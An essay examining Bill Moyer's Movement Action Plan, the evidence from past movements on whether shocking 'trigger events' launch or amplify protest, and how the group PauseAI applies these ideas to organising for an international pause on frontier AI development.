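# Bill Moyer's Movement Action Plan and trigger events in AI safety advocacy

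## Moyer's eight stages and four roles

The Movement Action Plan (MAP) is a model of how successful social movements develop through eight stages, usually over years or decades. The American activist Bill Moyer wrote it for other activists, who use it to work out where their movement stands and what to do next. In the fourth stage, a shocking incident, which Moyer calls a trigger event, and the protests that follow turn a neglected problem into a public issue. Some campaigners on AI risk have adopted this idea, especially at PauseAI, a group that wants an internationally agreed halt to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI. They argue that a serious AI incident can change policy only if a movement already exists when it happens.

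Moyer (1933–2002) grew up in Philadelphia and was working as an engineer when local Quakers introduced him to the theory of nonviolence. According to Mark and Paul Engler's essay in Dissent magazine, *Weathering the Ups and Downs of Social Movements*, Moyer helped persuade Martin Luther King to campaign for open housing in Chicago, worked on King's Poor People's Campaign of 1968, and later joined the movement against nuclear power.

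In February 1978 Moyer was due to speak to 45 organisers from the Clamshell Alliance, a New England group that had occupied the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant the previous spring. The occupation had made headlines around the world and inspired hundreds of new local groups, so he expected a cheerful audience. But Moyer (1987) recalls in *The Movement Action Plan* that they arrived "with heads bowed, dispirited, and depressed", because the plant was still being built. He sat up most of that night drafting a framework to show them how far they had come, and presented it in the morning. This origin explains much about the model. Moyer made it to encourage people he was sure were succeeding, and in 1987 he still gave its purpose as hope, effectiveness and less burnout.

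The movement journal *Dandelion* printed 12,000 copies of the first version of the Movement Action Plan in autumn 1986, and a revised edition followed in spring 1987. Moyer and three co-authors expanded the plan into a book, *Doing Democracy*, in 2001.

### Power, consent and hidden policy

Moyer starts from the claim that rulers depend on the ruled. The "powerholders", his word for the officials, companies and institutions that maintain the policy a movement opposes, can carry on only while the public cooperates or at least acquiesces. *Doing Democracy* applies this to military dictatorships as well as to the United States. Moyer therefore argues that a movement should aim at the public and expect the powerholders to be the last to change position. He thinks many activists half believe instead that society is a pyramid, in which change comes only from persuading the people at the top through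 lobbying, elections and the courts.

Moyer argues that the public tolerates policies that violate its values mostly because it does not know about them. He borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between official policies, which governments announce in moral language, and "operative" policies, which they actually follow and keep hidden. In his example, which was recent when he wrote, the Reagan administration officially complied with Congress's 1984 ban on government aid to the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but secretly kept supplying them. Moyer holds that people react more passionately to this kind of deception than to the bad conditions themselves, so much of a movement's work is exposing the gap between official and operative policies.

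Moyer's model depends heavily on this step, which assumes that the public would object if it knew. Exposure is much less effective where people already know and approve, or where they disagree about which value is at stake. Andreas Speck (2001), reviewing *Doing Democracy* for Peace News, raises a related doubt. He can see what the model offers a campaign for civil rights or against nuclear energy, but asks what it offers against racism or homophobia, where no clear set of powerholders maintains the problem.

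### The eight stages

In stage one, "normal times", a condition violates widely held values but hardly anyone notices. The opposition consists of professional organisations that lobby and litigate, small groups that protest on principle, and local groups that speak for the victims. They can do little beyond documenting the problem and staying in existence. The powerholders can protect the policy just by keeping the issue out of sight. Moyer guesses that 10 to 15 percent of the public disagrees with the policy at this point.

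In stage two, "prove the failure of institutions", opponents take their complaint to every regulator, council, legislature and court that ought to hear it. They mostly expect to lose, but they want a record of refusals to show that the ordinary channels do not work. The powerholders treat this as routine administration. Most of the public still backs the official policy, though opposition rises from about 10 to 20 percent.

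Much of stage three, "ripening conditions", is outside anyone's control. For the civil rights movement, Moyer lists the newly independent African states, the migration of Black southerners to northern cities, the growing number of Black college students and the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregation. Discontent spreads because conditions get worse, expectations rise, or identifiable victims make the problem concrete. New local groups form and lose patience with the professional organisations. Existing networks, such as churches, become available, and somebody tries a small protest that others can later copy. The powerholders are irritated but not worried. Opposition reaches 30 percent while the issue stays off the public agenda, and nobody, including the activists, expects the next stage.

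Stage four, "take-off", begins with a trigger event, which Moyer defines as a shocking, highly publicised incident that reveals a serious problem to the public "in a new and vivid way". His examples include the arrest of Rosa Parks on a Montgomery bus in 1955, NATO's announcement in 1979 that it would station new nuclear missiles in Europe, and the shooting of the Philippine opposition leader Ninoy Aquino at Manila airport in 1983. A trigger event can be an accident or a deliberate act by a government or the movement itself. At Seabrook, it was the mass arrest of the protesters. Powerholders can also exploit trigger events. Moyer cites the reported attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, which won the US government public support for escalating the war in Vietnam.

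According to Moyer, an incident leads to a new movement only when the opposition starts a dramatic nonviolent campaign immediately afterwards and local groups repeat it across the country. A week after Aquino's death, a million people joined a banned funeral march through Manila, and demonstrations then spread through the Philippines. Moyer favours actions that leave the authorities without a good response. When Black students sat down at segregated lunch counters, the police could arrest them and lose public sympathy, or do nothing and leave the restaurant to either serve them or stop doing business. Students in any southern town could hold their own sit-in the next day.

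The powerholders respond with a hard line and call the movement radical and irresponsible. The public hears two conflicting accounts for the first time, and opposition rises from 30 to 50 percent within a year or two. Yet Moyer insists that changing the powerholders' minds and policies is not a goal of this stage. His reasoning rests on public consent. If the central powerholders are the last to move, and do so only when a large, settled majority makes the old policy too hard to maintain, then opposition from half the public after two years will not be enough. Take-off can give a movement attention, a platform, public sympathy and recognition as the legitimate opposition.

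Activists who hoped take-off would achieve more enter stage five, which Moyer called an "identity crisis of powerlessness" in 1987 and the book renames "perception of failure". They have held large protests and gone to jail, and half the country agrees with them, but the policy hasn't changed. Moyer compares them to parents who scold a daughter with straight A grades for not graduating after two years of a four-year degree. Their discouragement grows as the short take-off stage ends, the crowds shrink and the press reports that the movement is dead. They are also worn out, and the loose organisation that suited a crisis becomes a burden after about six months. The more they learn about the problem, the less any partial gain seems to count. Many drop out. Others turn to militant tactics, which frighten an evenly divided public, while the powerholders escalate their policies and send in infiltrators.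 Not everyone goes through stage five, which happens at the same time as stage six and affects activists who haven't noticed that their movement has reached stage six.

Stage six, "majority public support", is the long stage. The work changes from crisis protest to petitions, talks, coalitions, local ballots and renewed use of the courts and legislatures, which start to yield some victories. According to Moyer, opposition to the present policy can reach 65 percent in the first few years, then climbs slowly to a maximum of about 85 percent. For a long time this opposition seems to have no effect. Half the public still fears the alternative more than it dislikes the present policy, so the movement has to make proposals as well as object. The powerholders change tactics, borrow the movement's language and negotiate for show, until some of their allies find it safer to defect.

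Re-trigger events, which belong mainly to this stage, are later incidents that return an existing movement's issue to public attention. Moyer's examples are the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. They differ from a first trigger event because organised groups are already there to respond. Moyer advises those groups to use the moment to educate the public, recruit and add pressure.

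In stage seven, a movement succeeds in one of three ways. In a "quiet showdown", the powerholders reverse their policy and declare victory. In "attrition", the old policy winds down over decades and hardly anyone notices. A "dramatic showdown" resembles take-off, with a sudden trigger event and mass protest, but policy changes fast. For example, the Selma marches began in March 1965 and the Voting Rights Act followed in August. Moyer attributes the difference to public opinion. At take-off, the trigger event reaches people who knew little about the problem, whereas in a dramatic showdown it reaches a large majority that has wanted change for years and lacked an occasion to act. On this account, a movement still in stage three should expect a shocking event to bring public attention rather than the quick legislation that can follow in stage seven.

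In stage eight, "continuing the struggle", about 80 percent of the public supports the new policy. The movement monitors the policy's enforcement, resists backlash from powerholders who have not given up, and turns to its other demands.

Moyer's percentages are an experienced organiser's rules of thumb, not based on a dataset, and he names no surveys for them. His figure for early opposition to nuclear power comes from statewide referendum results. The ceiling of 85 percent resembles his figure for opposition to the Vietnam War, which he gives as 83 percent in one place and 85 in another. His 1990 chart, reprinted in the handout *Four roles in successful social movements* (2024), shows 20 to 30 percent at stage three and 40 percent at take-off.

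### The four roles

Moyer first described the four roles in a separate booklet, *The Practical Strategist*, from which the Ulex Project (2021) has adapted charts for activists. The 2001 book combined the roles with the stages. A movement needs people to act as citizens, rebels, change agents and reformers. *Hacer la democracia* (Moyer, McAllister and colleagues, 2019), the Spanish edition of the book's central chapters, describes a good and a bad way of playing each role.

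The citizen affirms the society's values and shows that the movement stands at the society's centre. King and Nelson Mandela are the models. King asked the United States to live up to its own ideals and did not condemn it. People who play the role badly become either naive citizens, who believe official policy without question, or "super-patriots", who obey automatically.

Rebels protest through marches, blockades and civil disobedience to force an issue onto the agenda, and good rebels use these tactics as part of a strategy. Most of the book's warnings are about "negative rebels", who act from anger and despair, accept any means, and may consider it an achievement to have blocked a gate for half an hour longer than everybody else. They alienate the public so reliably that the authorities pay infiltrators to imitate them. Negative rebels are most common in the year after take-off, when publicity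 draws in newcomers and opportunists just as many of the original leaders leave exhausted.

Change agents are less visible. They educate and organise the majority, build coalitions and promote alternatives. Some fail by describing a perfect society without organising to achieve it, as Moyer and colleagues accuse certain anti-hunger projects of the 1970s of doing. Others fail by thinking too small, like neighbours who keep toxic waste out of their own district without asking where it goes instead.

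The reformer turns public agreement into laws and court rulings, then checks that officials carry them out. Most reformers work for professional organisations, and their typical fault is settling early for minor changes because they have come to identify with the officials they lobby. In the book's example, from the early 1980s, the movement's lobbyists in Washington secretly decided not to oppose new nuclear missiles because they thought even the most progressive members of Congress would not accept it. Meanwhile, local groups were fighting the same missiles in public.

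Rebels lead at take-off and change agents lead in the majority stage, though every stage needs all four roles. The scheme is useful for stopping people in different roles from fighting each other. Rebels tend to regard lobbying as a sell-out, and reformers fear that they will lose their access because of protest. In *What role were you born to play in social change?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2016), the activist George Lakey kept "rebel" but, with Moyer's permission, renamed the other three advocate, helper and organizer to make the differences sharper.

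In the book, Moyer, Finley and colleagues also added five case studies to the 1987 text, covering civil rights, nuclear energy, gay and lesbian rights, breast cancer and globalisation. Another new chapter, by Mary Lou Finley and Steven Soifer, compares MAP with academic theories of social movements.

### Limits and objections

Moyer did not think that movements go through the stages in order. He calls MAP "only a theoretical model, built from past experience", and warns that real movements will not fit it exactly or move through it smoothly. Each of a movement's demands has its own stage. He placed the Central America solidarity movement of the 1980s in three stages at once: the middle of stage seven for preventing a US invasion of Nicaragua, stage six for ending aid to the contras, and stage three for a regional peace settlement. The book develops this into a theory of sub-movements, each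 of which goes through the eight stages at its own pace, and adds that a later stage can contain features of all the earlier ones.

In the standard academic account, as the Englers' essay in Dissent summarises it, movements emerge, coalesce, become bureaucratic and decline, sometimes because they have been beaten and sometimes because they have won. Moyer found that such theories did little to help people living through the ups and downs. Finley and Soifer, according to Speck, show that MAP overlaps with many of these theories and has the advantage of combining their elements from an activist's point of view. That is a fair claim about MAP's usefulness, but it does not show that the sequence is right, since a model can share its parts with respectable theories and still put them in the wrong order.

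Moyer built his model from movements he judged successful. Testing whether a trigger event and a campaign bring about a take-off would also require cases in which both occurred and no take-off followed, and he does not collect them. Later applications have the same weakness. A 2006 thesis by Veronica Cederlund and Helena Larsson, listed in Commons Library's *Bill Moyer's Movement Action Plan and Four Roles of Activism*, finds that Sweden's largest nature conservation society already worked much as Moyer recommends, and suggests that this could explain its success. Another paper applies the eight stages to a successful Australian campaign against coal seam gas. Neither study compares its case with a failed campaign.

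The model is also very flexible. The 1987 text places the violation of Black Americans' civil rights in "normal times" until 1960, but treats Rosa Parks's arrest in 1955 as a trigger event; in the book, normal times end in 1950. Selma appears both as the take-off of a new voting rights movement and as a stage-seven showdown. Dividing the movement into sub-movements can explain all of this, but it could explain nearly any other sequence of events too. Moyer's treatment of bad news is more troubling. If the powerholders refuse to move, he reads their defiance as a possible sign of progress, because it exposes them further. He takes smaller national demonstrations as evidence that the movement has matured, and he thinks commentators who credit a victory to costs or interest rates are denying the movement its due. He may be right in each instance, but a failing movement would show much the same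 signs.

MAP is usually defended as a planning aid that nobody should test like a scientific theory, and for much of its content this seems right. Telling protesters not to expect a new law after a year is good advice even if the boundaries between the stages are arbitrary. The defence is weaker for a discouraged organiser's most important decision, whether to carry on, because there the model has to distinguish a lull from a defeat. In their Dissent essay, the Englers warn against reading MAP as a guarantee, note that Moyer himself admits on the book's first page that some movements fail miserably, and propose public opinion as the test. By that test, discouragement is misplaced if support has grown and justified if the movement has been driving potential supporters away. This gives at least one way to show that the model is wrong about a particular movement, although it depends on Moyer's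 premise that policy eventually follows opinion, and he allows decades for that.

Speck adds that the book is too centred on the United States. He also doubts that MAP is useful in undemocratic societies, though he had found it helpful in training work with Turkish antimilitarists.

Moyer's account of take-off is easier to check than his account of final success, because it covers a year or two and he states what causes take-off. He claims that a shocking incident starts a movement only where people are ready to organise around it at once. Incidents that no campaign followed and campaigns that grew without an incident would both help test his account.

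## How trigger events work, and the evidence from other movements

Moyer describes take-off in five steps: earlier organising, a shocking incident, public outrage, an immediate nonviolent campaign, and the repetition of that campaign in many places. He thinks each step depends on the one before it.

### The mechanism

Organising has to come first because nobody can build local groups and train protesters in the few days when an incident dominates the news. The incident then gives those groups a large audience thinking about the problem at the same time, which they cannot produce by ordinary campaigning.

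Moyer thought the outrage came mainly from discovering a deception, as in the Iran-contra affair of 1986. President Reagan had promised never to deal with terrorists, and his popularity fell sharply when Americans learned that his administration had secretly sold arms to Iran. If Moyer is right, a flood should make a poor trigger event unless officials had hidden the danger, while an accident at a plant that regulators had called safe should make a good one.

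The campaign has to start at once, while people are still angry. Moyer called protests that leave the authorities without a good response "dilemma demonstrations". The lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960 worked this way because the counter was where segregation happened, so students who sat down and waited for service were obstructing the policy whatever the police did. A march past the restaurant would not have created this dilemma, since the owner could wait for it to go by.

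Sit-ins also spread across the South within weeks after four students began one in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960. In Moyer's view, this repetition turns one protest into a movement because it gives people who have seen the news something to do in their own town.

The sit-ins don't quite fit the five steps, however, because the protest itself was the shock, with no separate incident before it. The same is true of the case Moyer describes in most detail.

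### Seabrook, Three Mile Island and Fermi

In spring 1976, federal regulators approved construction of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. The Clamshell Alliance held a small occupation of the site a few weeks later and announced a mass occupation for the following spring. It took the idea from Wyhl in West Germany, where 25,000 people had occupied a planned reactor site. It could also draw on activists who had been left without a cause when the Vietnam War ended. In 1977 the police arrested 1,414 people at Seabrook and held them in armouries around the state for about two weeks. Reporters interviewed the prisoners every day, and supporters began demonstrating elsewhere before the prisoners were released.

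*Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, Downey's ethnographic study of the group, also traces its national recognition to the two weeks in detention. Despite the publicity, the Alliance's members fell out over consensus decision-making and civil disobedience, the two practices that had made it famous, and it split within a few years.

The trigger event was the movement's own action, which its organisers had planned for about a year. Seabrook is good evidence that a prepared group can create a trigger event, but it provides little evidence of what a group can do with an accident. It also fits Moyer's definition awkwardly, because the arrests showed that more than a thousand people would go to jail to stop a reactor but revealed nothing new about reactors themselves. The long detention gave those people time to explain their reasons, and the story would probably have been much smaller if the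 state had released everybody the next morning.

Two years later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Moyer treats this as a re-trigger event because a national movement already existed. But there had been no prominent anti-nuclear movement around the plant, so for local people the accident was closer to a first trigger.

Walsh and Warland (1983) studied how residents responded to the Three Mile Island accident in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*. They combined interviews with information from the local protest organisations, and counted as activists only people who took part in an organised group. Only 5 percent of residents were undecided about whether the plant should reopen, yet 87 percent of those who opposed reopening took no part in the organised opposition. Those who did join were more liberal than the rest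 and had more contacts outside the area. They had also been more politically active before the accident and were more likely to have already opposed nuclear power.

This is strong evidence that a frightening accident does not by itself turn most people living nearby into activists. But a movement doesn't need most of them, and 13 percent of opponents is a high rate of participation for any cause. Just over a quarter of the non-participants said they had not known of any active group, which was the most common reason given. Some of them might have joined an organisation that was already visible, which supports Moyer's emphasis on preparation.

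Preparation was not the only route into protest. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) used surveys, newsletters and fieldwork to compare activists from four community organisations that formed in response to the accident. They found two paths into activism, with people in two of the communities less likely to join through established social networks. The accident seems to have brought in some people whom no existing network would have reached.

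Moyer considers an earlier accident, at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, similar to Three Mile Island. There was no movement in 1966 and no protest followed, whereas Three Mile Island led to a great deal of protest in 1979, when a movement existed. But Moyer also reports that the authorities did not tell the public about the Fermi accident, so even well-organised people could not have protested against it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the movement from the effect of publicity, and by Moyer's own definition an unpublicised accident is not a trigger event.

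### The decline and return of American nuclear power

Moyer measures the anti-nuclear movement's success by the number of reactors in operation, under construction or on order. The US government had wanted 1,000 working plants by 2000.

| End of period | Reactors operating | Operating, being built or on order |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 52 | 260 |
| 1976 | 62 | 237 |
| 1978 | 71 | 195 |
| 1987 | 98 | 123 |

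The total fell by more than half while the number of working reactors nearly doubled. The industry finished many of the plants it had started and gave up on the rest.

Reactor orders began to fall before the mass arrests at Seabrook in 1977, which weakens the claim that the protests caused the decline. Utilities ordered more than 25 reactors a year in the early 1970s, but only six in 1975 and 1976 together, and they cancelled more than 20 in those two years. Moyer also wrote in 1987 that there had been no effective new orders for 14 years, which puts the last lasting order around 1973, four years before take-off.

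The usual economic explanation fits these dates better. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, while construction costs and interest rates rose. Moyer rejects such explanations, which he sees as a way of denying the movement credit. His best evidence for an effect on costs also comes from before Seabrook. In 1976 Missouri voters stopped utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, and campaigners then won similar changes in other states. These changes made reactors harder to finance. Opponents also fought plants through long licensing hearings, though Moyer considers those hearings mostly futile.

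Companies' decisions about reactors also influenced protest. In American communities between 1960 and 1995, anti-nuclear protest tended to rise after a company cancelled a planned reactor and to fall after it decided to finish one. The movement may therefore have grown as the reactor count fell partly because activists were encouraged by cancellations that had other causes. The movement probably made an expensive technology more expensive, and it may well have stopped some plants that would otherwise have survived, but its take-off in 1977 can't have started the decline.

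Moyer predicted that if the trend continued, nuclear power would die out early in the 21st century, as reactors reached the end of their 25-year lives. He was right that the hundreds of planned reactors would never be built, but owners have kept the existing ones running far longer than he expected. The United States has 94 reactors, only four fewer than in 1987, and they generate 19 percent of its electricity, according to Energy Collective's *The future of nuclear energy in the US and worldwide* (2026).

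Public opinion has changed even more. Moyer reported that 78 percent of Americans opposed building more reactors. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) surveyed 1,133 people and found that 81 percent considered it important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar for affordable electricity. That is much easier to agree with than building reactors, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But 72 percent also supported converting retired coal plants into nuclear plants, and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (Brenan, 2026) reports rising support in Gallup's polling too.

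Money explains much of the recent history of nuclear power. The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants, including one at Three Mile Island. All three closed early, largely because their electricity was too expensive, according to a news agency story summarised in nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). Electricity demand is now growing after about two decades of little change, according to Saunders and Poneman's *Can America Build Enough Nuclear Reactors?* (2026). New reactors are still very expensive to build. The two newest, in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, according to Energy Collective's *Pros and cons of nuclear energy* (2026).

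Moyer warned that opponents could reverse a success before it was complete, but he expected the danger to come from powerholders who had never accepted defeat, not from the public changing its mind. In his model, public opposition to current policies rises from one stage to the next, and the model does not account for a movement that wins a large majority and then loses it.

### Fukushima and genetically modified food

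The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 allows a better comparison than Fermi because countries around the world learned of the same accident at the same time. In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) followed 12 established democracies for two years, using news agency reports, opinion surveys, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials. They concluded that intense protest was more likely where opponents could draw on existing organisations and an existing policy debate. Policy change was more likely where that protest matched public opinion and had the backing of major political allies. The study was meant to develop a theory, and they offer both conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

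Germany had all these conditions. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a nuclear phase-out about a decade earlier, and Angela Merkel's government had recently delayed it, so Germans were already arguing about nuclear power. After the accident, Merkel's party lost the conservative state of Baden-Württemberg to a Green premier. Three months later the German parliament voted to end nuclear power by 2022, as DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* recounts.

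In France, a poll in the following months found that 57 percent of people wanted to end the country's reliance on nuclear power. According to PBS's *Did Fukushima Quash the Global "Nuclear Renaissance"?*, President Sarkozy refused to consider it. A shocking event and majority support were not enough to change policy. But France also got more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants, so a phase-out would have cost far more than in Germany, and movements and allies don't fully explain the difference between the two countries.

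Japan's experience casts some doubt on Moyer's insistence on an immediate campaign. New protest groups joined older ones soon after the nuclear accident, but the largest demonstrations came more than a year later, in mid-2012, in response to the prime minister's order to restart two reactors.

Policy scholars study such incidents as "focusing events", a term Thomas Birkland uses for sudden, rare and harmful events that draw public and official attention to a problem. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) write in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that these events can reveal policy failures, mobilise groups and open a period in which policy might change, but that their effects vary by time and issue. In 1998 Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the effect depended heavily on which groups already worked on the issue and how they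 were organised. He also found that some groups respond to an event by trying to contain the issue. Moyer's powerholders do the same after take-off, but an organised industry can begin as soon as the incident happens and may be better prepared than the activists.

In the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) food, long-standing groups used events that had little to do with their issue. Campaigners, including the German Greens, had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s, when most people did not know what these crops were. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. GM crops began arriving in Europe that same month, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France between 1996 and 1999,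 and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several countries imposed their own bans, supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and in 1999 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops for several years.

The cattle disease destroyed public trust in officials who had vouched for food, which is the kind of outrage Moyer describes. Campaigners who already had an argument about food safety could use this distrust, even though neither the disease nor the sheep had any logical connection with the safety of GM food. They didn't need large crowds, because their protests were often small, such as stunts at company offices and the destruction of test crops. Green parties also sat in several national governments, each of which could obstruct approvals for the whole of Europe. Moyer's model mostly leaves out such advantages. The case fits the idea that early organising helps, but it can't show how much of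 the result was due to it.

### Starting a movement or amplifying one

Moyer believes that a trigger event followed by a campaign can create a new movement. Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest, is more doubtful. Its 2025 Waging Nonviolence article, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, lists trigger events as one of five ingredients of a movement, along with grievances, leaders and stories, resources, and political opportunities. The article argues that trigger events mostly "amplify the message" of existing movements. Its examples are Chernobyl, which mobilised anti-nuclear campaigners, and the murder of George Floyd, which revived Black Lives Matter.

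Moyer also requires local groups and networks to exist before the event, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. At Seabrook, the existing Clamshell Alliance gained an enormous audience. But hundreds of new groups then appeared in places where it had no members, and "amplify" seems too weak a word for that. The Three Mile Island accident falls in between, because it produced new local organisations, but most of the people who joined them already had political experience.

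Campaigners sometimes cite expert opinion as a reason to organise before an event. In Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, 120 academics rated what makes movements succeed. Of the organisational factors, they ranked the ability to mobilise and grow quickly in response to external events highest. The sample was not random. Social Change Lab invited about 100 academics whose work it admired or who edited leading journals, just over half replied, and it asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. The survey also did not cover whether movements should build organisations in advance. Apollo Academic Surveys, which ran the survey with Social Change Lab, listed the capacity to run large campaigns as a separate item in its questionnaire, and the academics ranked it lower. One can reasonably infer that a group must exist before it can grow quickly, but the survey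 did not test this.

Incidents that led to no lasting movement are harder to study, since few people write their history. Two American mass shootings are a closer comparison than Fermi and Three Mile Island, because both received enormous publicity. In October 2017 a gunman killed about 60 people at a concert in Las Vegas, and no national protest movement followed. In February 2018 another gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Students there began campaigning within days, existing gun-control organisations helped them, and marches took place across the country the next month. The number of deaths did not decide the outcome. The Parkland students knew each other and met every day, whereas the concert audience went home to many different places.

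Even a movement that takes off may not change many minds. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons studied 14 protest movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including gun control, immigration and the environment. They compared Twitter activity, Google searches and frequent opinion surveys before and after each one began. The protests often produced a burst of interest online but had little measurable effect on political attitudes. The exception was the 2020 protests after George Floyd's murder, which changed views on racial discrimination. Black Lives Matter had existed since 2013, so this fits Social Change Lab's account. But the gun-control marches also had established organisations behind them, and Gethin and Pons found no similar change in opinion.

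## How AI safety organisers use the model

In mid-2026 PauseAI published a long strategy post that draws on both Moyer and the Englers. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe a member of the European Parliament who hears a convincing briefing on catastrophic AI risk but does nothing, because none of her voters have raised the subject and acting would mean a fight with a growing industry. They had met a version of this problem at a conference PauseAI held in Brussels that February, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. They propose organising voters who care about AI risk, so that politicians have enough public support to act on it. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and the post is also a funding appeal, so its account of PauseAI's achievements needs some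 caution.

### What comes from Moyer and what comes from the Englers

Da Rui and Fournes take only the four roles from Moyer, not his eight stages or his account of take-off. Their ideas about events come from Mark and Paul Engler's 2016 book *This Is an Uprising*, which describes a "moment of the whirlwind", a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual membership. In their version, a single event can set off this surge and briefly make an otherwise impossible policy achievable, "but only for a movement already built and waiting to seize it".

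Moyer told activists not to expect take-off to change policy. A surge that ends in a treaty is more ambitious, and looks more like the dramatic showdown of his seventh stage.

Da Rui and Fournes assign the four roles as follows:

| Role | Who fills it in AI safety |
|---|---|
| Citizen | Members of the public who understand the problem, science communicators, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
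| Change agent | PauseAI, which organises concerned people into local groups |
| Reformer | Policy organisations such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which draft proposals and brief politicians |
| Rebel | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

The last row differs from Moyer's model, which defines rebels by their tactics. By that definition, people who blockade an AI laboratory because they fear extinction are rebels, while a union that lobbies against AI layoffs is not. Da Rui and Fournes accept that the field needs radical activists to widen the range of acceptable opinion, but they describe the anti-AI groups mostly as a danger because of their inflammatory language and occasional violence. PauseAI also holds protests, but it uses them to show politicians how many people care, and it tries to look mainstream.

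### Five conditions for a pause

PauseAI wants a binding international treaty that halts the training of the most capable AI systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. Da Rui and Fournes think this requires:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible choice;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive;
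4. a technical and legal framework that governments can use immediately;
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

PauseAI works on the public mandate, the political will and the capacity to respond to events. It leaves elite agreement and the technical framework mainly to experts and policy organisations.

Da Rui and Fournes believe governments will almost certainly need a shock to overcome their inertia, so the movement's capacity to respond to one matters. After a shock, a movement has to explain what happened, give newcomers something to do and present politicians with a demand before attention fades. It can do this only if it already has organisers, contacts and a demand its members agree on. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries reached earlier moratoriums, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They think AI needs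 one because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing to develop it.

One reader of the post offered as a counterexample the US government's ban on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, which no organised public had asked for. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that one executive can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly. The government lifted the ban within three weeks, which fits his point. But the ban also shows that an official with the right powers can restrict a leading model much faster than any movement could.

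### Preparation and its cost

PauseAI grows by training organisers who then train others. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign of 1964, in which friendships with other participants and earlier activism were better predictors of who turned up than strength of belief. In February 2026 about 80 people from 15 countries attended a PauseAI training conference in Brussels, and some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks.

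PauseAI is a federation with national groups in more than 15 countries. Chapters adopt a common charter, mission and code of conduct, but otherwise run their own campaigns. The central team can revoke a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name. Chapters have a tool called Activoice that lets supporters send a personalised email to their representatives in under a minute. The French chapter estimates that it has sent more than 1,000 emails this way. In a campaign around an AI summit in India, 12 chapters generated thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

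PauseAI had used its rapid-response system once by the time of the post, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. Da Rui and Fournes report that many volunteers found the message useful for understanding the release and explaining it to others. They report no resulting recruits, meetings or political commitments. This is reasonable evidence that PauseAI can inform its own members quickly, which is only the first step in turning an event into political action.

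A larger opportunity came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do about it. Fournes, in a post headed "Crunch Time is Now", urged everyone in AI safety to drop their other work for a few days and contact journalists and politicians. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, to convene a summit. He also said that PauseAI was short of capacity and needed volunteers immediately, although by his own theory a movement should have those people before the event.

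PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026. A handful of people came to its first protest in May 2023. In February 2026, PauseAI and groups concerned about AI's present harms organised a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. About 300 people joined, making it the largest AI safety protest up to then. Around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than the organisation could take in. Da Rui and Fournes estimate that PauseAI needs $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to carry out their growth plan.

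They expected the money to run out in October 2026. Soon after the post appeared, Fournes announced a donation that would cover about two more months of costs, until roughly December, and said that PauseAI would return to a volunteer-run structure if fundraising failed. PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*), but that turnout does not show that it can keep paying its staff. Four days later, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) said that grassroots groups were still very underfunded and needed money within weeks.

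### The argument in numbers

The case for building a movement now rests on five premises:

1. A serious AI event is likely while there is still time to prevent a catastrophe.
2. The event will briefly make strong policy possible.
3. An organised movement is much more likely than an unorganised public to get that policy adopted.
4. Nobody can build the movement after the event, because the opportunity will be too short.
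5. The movement will not do enough harm to cancel its benefits.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not PauseAI's, show how these premises combine. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a usable event, and a movement has a 10 percent chance of converting that event into a pause if it has prepared, but only a 2 percent chance if it hasn't. Preparation then raises the overall chance of a pause from 1 percent to 5 percent. That would be an enormous return on a few million dollars if a pause prevented a catastrophe.

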